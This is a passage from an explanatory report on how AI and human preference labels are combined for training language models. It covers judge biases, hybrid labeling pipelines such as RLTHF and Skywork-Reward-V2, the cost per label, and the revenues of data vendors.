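- **Position.** Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected the AI's choice, especially with smaller judges. They asked for every judgment twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A an 80% chance when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%. A judge that always picks the first answer ends up at 50%, so the method removes the bias but cannot recover a preference that the judge never had.
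- **Length and style.** According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one reward model with 70 billion parameters was right on 80% of RM-Bench pairs when the styles matched, but on only 54% when the worse answer looked better. Lee and colleagues' policies wrote longer answers after training on either human or AI labels, so this bias is not peculiar to machines.
- **Their own writing.** Lambert cites research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that language models favor answers they wrote themselves. This is a particular risk when a developer uses the same model to write answers and to label them.

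AI judges can also learn from human labels to favor padded or flattering answers, and testing them against the same annotators' labels will not reveal this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues add that labels that don't reflect a real preference are also a problem for constitutional AI and any other method that treats human judgments as ground truth.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

In a mixed system, a language model labels most pairs and people label the rest. Lambert says that more recent work on a broad range of tasks, including *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues, favors sending hard pairs to people and most others to AI. The difficulty is finding the pairs the AI got wrong without asking people about all of them.

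Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for pairs whose labels conflict with the rest of the data:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a description of the task, written principles and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. People check a very small sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from the top of the ranking, to make sure that the language model has understood the task.
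4. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the system flips labels automatically.
5. People label pairs just above that point, where errors are common but the right answer is less clear.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, then repeats the process.

"RLTHF: Targeted Human Feedback for LLM Alignment" describes a method in which an AI model labels the data and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, this reached the quality of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human effort. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labeled data, though part of that gain may come from the method's filtering of training pairs.

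Like other cleaning methods, this one can miss a bias that most of the labels share. If the language model always prefers padded answers, the wrong labels will rise to the top of the ranking, where people check fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If 5% are wrong, they will see fewer than five mistakes on average, which they could easily mistake for ordinary disagreement.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a large, expensive AI judge instead of people to compare only the pairs of answers that a cheaper reward model is uncertain about. This can improve accuracy on unfamiliar answers, but it misses the reward model's confident mistakes because those pairs are never sent to the judge.

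### Using human labels to correct AI labels

Developers can also use human labels to measure an AI judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer in 62% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 of those pairs that people also label, the judge chooses the longer answer 61% of the time and people choose it 54% of the time. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 62% gives an estimate that people would choose the longer answer in 55% of all the pairs.

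The number of labels this simple correction saves depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, a corrected estimate using 1,000 human labels is about as precise as one using 2,600 human labels alone. If they disagree on 25%, the rate for objective questions in the Skywork comparison, the correction saves almost no labels. More refined versions give weaker judges less weight and can still save some.

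*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for bias in AI labels used for preference training, and reports better results than mixing human and AI labels without it. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from mixing them. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related correction to image generators. The method was competitive with training on human labels alone but used far fewer of them. Its advantage over training on uncorrected AI labels was largest when those labels differed most from human ones.

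### Twenty-six million pairs from a small human core

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest openly documented mixed system of this kind. The Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models.

Humans worked only on the first stage, which ran for eight rounds and covered roughly a million pairs. Annotators labeled a "gold" set, and language models labeled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones and searched for new pairs similar to those it had got wrong. They retrieved up to eight new pairs for each mistake. If the reward model had been right with a probability of 60%, they retrieved four, and at 95% only one. Language models then labeled the new pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs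 as examples.

The second stage used no annotators. The team trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels. The system kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best first-stage reward model. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs, less than 2% of the final set. The true number may be much lower, because a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total.

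This small share of human labels had a large effect. In a test on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering gave a gain of 2.3 points over the starting reward model. But a second experiment showed that people needed help too:

| What annotators could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
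| Also an AI's notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under a strict protocol | 3.2 |

The subsets of data in this experiment differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. The large gain came from people who used AI tools and remained responsible for the verdict. The results therefore support combining human judgment with AI tools more than using human labels alone.

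The second stage seems to have extended the human judgments fairly well. In spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels the system kept and 92% of those it flipped. Flipping can be worthwhile at that accuracy. Adding flipped pairs from the 14 million rejected ones raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, although flipping usually did worse than removal in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

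The new reward model also produced a better policy. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with it, compared with 34.4 after training with the better of two older Skywork reward models. Language models also judge the answers on these benchmarks, so they may share some of the reward model's preferences. On the team's own human-labeled test, the new reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

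This evidence is strongest for questions with a fairly clear answer. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, and more than 95% were in English. The team acknowledges that its strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

### A small audit sample or a lasting need

On one view, AI judges will eventually do most of the labeling, while people write the rules and check a sample of the labels. Bai and colleagues argued in 2022 for using less but better human supervision. The Skywork team found language models more efficient and reliable than its annotators on mathematics and programming, where few annotators were experts. AI judges also improve as their underlying models do, while annotators' speed changes little.

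Even an audit sample would require a steady supply of labels. Estimating how often people choose the longer of two answers, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, takes about 385 labels. Doing so separately in 20 subject areas takes 7,700, and reducing the margin to 2 points in each area takes about 48,000. These numbers are small compared with 26 million pairs, but a developer would have to repeat much of the work after changing the judge, the rules or the kind of answers the policy produces.

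The opposing view is that people do more than check results. Someone has to decide which values a judge applies, and Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles ad hoc and that a wider group should develop future ones. A judge also needs some grasp of a task before its labels are useful. *RLTHF* assumes the judge has this, but that assumption may fail in a new field or with an organization's private rules. The Skywork team did not get satisfactory results from fully automatic curation, but it could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale, so its result may not apply to the judges available in late 2026.

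Lambert describes AI feedback as the default for much of post-training, but says that leading developers still treat human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage. Some of that advantage may come from users' prompts and clicks rather than paid labels. Spending on human data has also shifted towards writing prompts and difficult tasks. No study has established the best balance of human and AI labels across all subjects.

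Anthropic still uses a constitution, although Lambert notes that its methods have changed substantially since 2022. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its 2026 model Composer 2.5 partly with a judge that checks the model's work against a list of common bugs. When the judge finds one, it inserts a hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have done with that hint. This requires no preference labels, but people still have to decide which bugs belong on the list and check that the judge detects them.

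## What human preference labels cost

AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. Few prices for a single human preference label are public, but one can estimate the cost from the annotator's time and pay, the vendor's share, the work of checking labels, and the labels the developer discards.

### From minutes to a price per label

The main costs combine as follows:

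cost per usable label = (minutes / 60) × hourly pay / annotators' share of the price × (1 + checking) / share of labels kept

Time per label is the least certain input. Reading a short prompt and two 300-word answers takes almost three minutes at 240 words a minute, not counting the time to judge them. Based on their output, Skywork's annotators, who used search engines and language models, spent at most 16 to 24 minutes per label if they worked a 40-hour week. The example below assumes 5 minutes for a general annotator and 20 for an expert.

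The evidence on pay is better. The feature *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge AI, one of the largest data vendors, paid general annotators around $30 an hour. Mercor, which recruits specialists such as lawyers and doctors, pays up to $200 an hour, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents, so its customers pay about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor. The example applies the same ratio to Surge, whose share could be quite different.

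Two more inputs are assumptions. The first is that checks add 10% to the work, with gold questions on one pair in 20 and a second look at another one in 20. The second is that 20% of the labels are lost, rounded up from the 17% lost by discarding half of the first two batches in a six-batch contract.

| Step | General annotator | Highly paid expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for one comparison | $2.50 | $66.67 |
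| Price including the vendor's share | $3.75 | $100.00 |
| With checking | $4.13 | $110.00 |
| Per usable label, after discards | $5.16 | $137.50 |
| Per usable pair with three labels | $15.47 | $412.50 |

The expert label costs about 27 times as much as the general label because the expert earns 6.7 times as much per hour and takes four times as long. Both totals are proportional to the time spent per label. At 1,000 labels a week, or 2.4 minutes each, the general label would cost $2.48. Neither total includes the cost of the developer's own staff, who write the instructions and read disputed pairs.

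The $200 rate is probably rare. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day per contractor, or 40 minutes of work at $200 an hour.

### The price of an AI label

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an AI judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 tokens of reasoning costs 2 cents per verdict. Asking it twice, with the order of the answers swapped, costs 4 cents, about 130 times less than the general annotator's label and 3,400 times less than the expert's. Even if the token price were ten times higher, the AI label would still be far cheaper.

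Checking an AI judge against human labels reduces its cost advantage. Labeling 100,000 pairs with the judge costs $4,000. Having people label 1,000 of those pairs to measure the judge's bias adds $5,200 if they are general annotators, or $137,500 if they are experts. With experts, human labels account for 97% of the total cost, though they are only 1% of the verdicts. A developer who uses experts and wants to save more money therefore has to reduce the number of expert checks, since a cheaper judge would barely change the total.

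### One label on 30,000 pairs, or three on 10,000

At the general annotator's price, 30,000 usable judgments cost about $155,000. The developer can collect one judgment on each of 30,000 pairs, or have three people label each of 10,000 pairs and keep the majority verdict.

If each label is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is right with a probability of

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

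The smaller dataset looks much cleaner, with 16% wrong labels instead of 25%. But on near-ties, where error-free labels would split evenly, the information in a label is proportional to (2 × accuracy − 1)². In units of error-free labels, the two plans give:

30,000 single labels: 30,000 × 0.50² = 7,500

10,000 majority labels: 10,000 × 0.6875² = 4,727

The single labels carry about 59% more information for the same money. A majority verdict is worth 1.9 single labels but costs three.

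The result changes somewhat on clearer pairs and with training methods that use all three votes instead of only the majority. The table shows how many single labels it takes to match three votes on one pair. In the last column, error-free labels would favor the same kind of answer 90% of the time.

| What training uses | Near-tie | 90% pair |
|---|---|---|
| The majority verdict | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| All three votes | 2.1 | 3.4 |

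Repe**labels** are worth their cost only when the value exceeds three, which happens on clear pairs if training uses every vote. If all three votes on such a pair favor the usually worse kind of answer, there is a 75% chance that the pair really is an exception, compared with 25% if only two do. A majority label discards this information because it records both results the same way.

These figures also assume that new pairs are free. If annotators have to write the prompts, as Meta's did for Llama 2, each new pair costs extra. For majority labels on near-ties, repeat judgments of the same pair become better value than new pairs once preparing a pair costs about 1.25 times as much as judging it. For a five-minute comparison, that is just over six minutes of preparation.

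A developer still needs some repeats to estimate how reliable the annotators are, and to build a more accurate test set.

For these uses, a developer needs to label only some of the pairs three times. With a budget of 30,000 judgments, labeling 1,000 pairs three times uses 3,000 and leaves 27,000 for new pairs. This reduces the total information on near-ties by only about 4% and lets the developer measure agreement to within about 3 percentage points.

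Neither plan corrects a bias that the annotators share, so part of the budget is better spent on a few judges without it.

### What a contract buys

Lambert says a smaller six-week contract is worth about $500,000, but not how many labels it includes. At the prices in the example, that amount would buy about 97,000 labels from general annotators or 3,600 from highly paid experts. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $7.3 million at the general annotators' rate. That figure is calculated from recent pay and is not what Meta spent in 2023.

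Vendors often discount the first batches, so the first price a new customer sees may be misleadingly low. They also tend to favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a small team may wait longer for its data. Lambert describes repeated cases in which vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms often forbid customers from openly releasing the data or the models trained on it.

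Unused labels can affect the total cost more than the hourly rate does. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. If a developer uses only half of the labels, the general annotator's label in the example costs $8.25 instead of $5.16. A team without working training code could lose more money on unused labels than it would save with a cheaper vendor.

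### What vendors earn

Company revenues show how much money goes into human data as a whole. The original report on Mercor's accounts is The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year total came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. (The summary by 茄子 mistakenly describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier.)

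Gross revenue includes the money that goes straight to contractors. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Mercor's earlier figures also reportedly counted everything customers paid. If two-thirds of the $614 million went to contractors, Mercor kept about $205 million to cover its other costs and profit.

Mercor has continued to grow since. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported in July that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year. The daily pay of $4 million reported in August is consistent with this. It comes to about $1.5 billion a year, which implies revenue of about $2.2 billion if contractors receive two-thirds.

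*Feeding the machine* puts Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion, compared with a reported $870 million for its rival Scale AI. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese industry report by 硅星人Pro, puts Surge's revenue at about $1.2 billion, citing a Forbes interview with its founder.

Chinese developers buy from the same companies. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), two data-labeling entrepreneurs gave Forbes that figure after hearing it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is a second-hand estimate, not a sum of known contracts. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, while AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, has at least $50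 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

None of these sums measures spending on preference labels. The Forbes estimate covers data-labeling services in general. Mercor also sells tests of AI agents and help with post-training, and in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), describes plans to sell both to ordinary businesses. Vendors also write rubrics, set expert problems and build *training environments*, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. According to AllMind AI's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*, Anthropic was reportedly considering spending more than $1 billion on such environments.

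Estimates of how many labels developers buy depend heavily on the unknown share of annotation spending that goes to preference labels. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, says that each leading AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. If a tenth of that went to preference labels, it would buy about 19 million general labels or 730,000 expert ones at the example's prices. A 1% share would buy a tenth as many, and no public figure rules out either share.

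### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that high-quality human data is now the main marginal cost of training a leading model. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total published compute cost of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

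The ratio compares a whole industry's spending on data with the compute cost of a handful of training runs. Vendor revenue covers every customer and project during the year, including failed experiments and data for models that were never released. The compute total covers only the final training run of each selected model. Zhu and Kang say they exclude the cost of building data centers and the research before the final run, but they don't make the same exclusion for data.

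Counting the rest of the compute reverses the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and another $1 billion on research compute, which is spread over several years in the accounts. Scale and Surge together earned about $2.1 billion from all their customers that year, less than OpenAI alone spent on training compute.

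Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. An 88-fold rise in total vendor revenue is implausible, because it would mean that the group, which includes Scale, earned only about $25 million in 2023. The figure may instead be an average of the companies' separate growth rates. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the increase to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, and do not expect such growth to continue.

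Zhu and Kang's two case studies are closer to a fair comparison because each looks at a single model. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 training examples and $500,000 of compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume that paying a person to label each example would cost $100, which makes data 28 times as expensive as compute in the first case and 167 times in the second.

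The ratios depend almost entirely on that $100 per example. For MiniMax-M1, data costs more than compute if an example costs over $3.57. At the general annotator's $5.16, the ratio is 1.4 instead of 28, and at 4 cents for an AI label it is about 0.01. The examples are also reinforcement learning material rather than preference labels, and such material often needs an expert's solution or a checkable answer. $360 can only pay for fine-tuning a model that someone else has already trained at much greater expense. The case studies do support the narrower claim that expert data can easily cost more than compute when a team fine-tunes an existing model.

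Company spending figures are a more direct test. Epoch AI compiled them for three developers, using filings from two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 and press reports about Anthropic.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
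| Staff | Included in "everything else" | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | 2,900 | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Purchased data is not listed separately but should fall under "everything else", with marketing, rent and other costs. At MiniMax and Z.ai, that entire category is smaller than research compute. Staff costs also include some data work. 硅星人Pro cites people familiar with DeepSeek who say that nine in ten of its researchers work on data. But even if all spending on staff and everything else were for data, research compute would still be larger at all three companies. The margin is thin only at MiniMax, where staff and everything else total $134 million and research compute $142 million.

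The Anthropic column is the least certain because it rests on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion that Hovde estimates for each leading lab, data would have cost about a quarter as much as its research compute. The share would be smaller for OpenAI, whose research and development cost about $19 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures repeated in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an internal OpenAI forecast that acquiring training data would cost $500 million for one year and that this cost would fall.

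Compute spending has grown since then. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the filing shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same six months was 7% of that amount. If Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a separate figure for human data, it would be the best evidence yet on whether Zhu and Kang's claim holds at a leading developer. Epoch AI's breakdown of the two Chinese filings doesn't give one.

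### From comparisons to whole tasks

The work that developers buy has changed a lot since 2022, when choosing the better of two chatbot answers was a new kind of job. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, described the sequence to 硅星人Pro. Crowd workers first sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures. Comparisons for RLHF came next, and then vendors hired people with doctorates and mathematics medals to write solutions and grading criteria. *Feeding the machine* gives one reason for the change, calling preference data "a crude signal".

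A typical order in late 2026 consists of a task, an environment and an automatic way of scoring the result. In one example, a manager asks the model to arrange a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week but doesn't say who. The vendor has to build a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, and fill them with clues about who the manager wants to meet. Experts then write the scoring criteria. A single task can have 40 or 50 criteria, and sometimes more than 100.

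Prices reflect the extra work. People in the Chinese industry told 硅星人Pro that one record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan (about $1,480). These are asking prices from unnamed insiders. They don't show that preference labels have become more expensive, because a comparison made by a general annotator in 2022 and an expert's simulated office in 2026 are different products, and neither has a public price series.

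A task with automatic scoring costs more than a preference label but can be a cheaper source of training signal, because it can score every new attempt, while a label judges only one pair of answers. If a model attempts a $1,480 task 1,000 times, each score costs $1.48, less than a third of the price of the general annotator's label, plus computing time. The saving depends on the scoring being right, because a flaw in the criteria affects all 1,000 scores.

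Vendors can also resell tasks more easily than preference labels. Mahapatra says some datasets go to a single lab, while vendors can sell others to several customers and spread the cost of experts and software. Preference labels that compare answers from one developer's own model are harder to resell, because on-policy data for one company is off-policy for another. Resale may partly explain why Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, as 茄子 reports. If the whole increase came from higher prices for the same work, a customer who now pays $1.50 per dollar of contractor pay would pay about $2.27 in 2030.

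Copying data can cost much less than producing it. In March 2026 a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, and the files were allegedly on sale for $1 million. Mercor was paying its contractors more than that every day, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*.

硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on each dataset they buy and retrain models without it to see whether it made a difference. Some have stopped buying from vendors whose data was poor.
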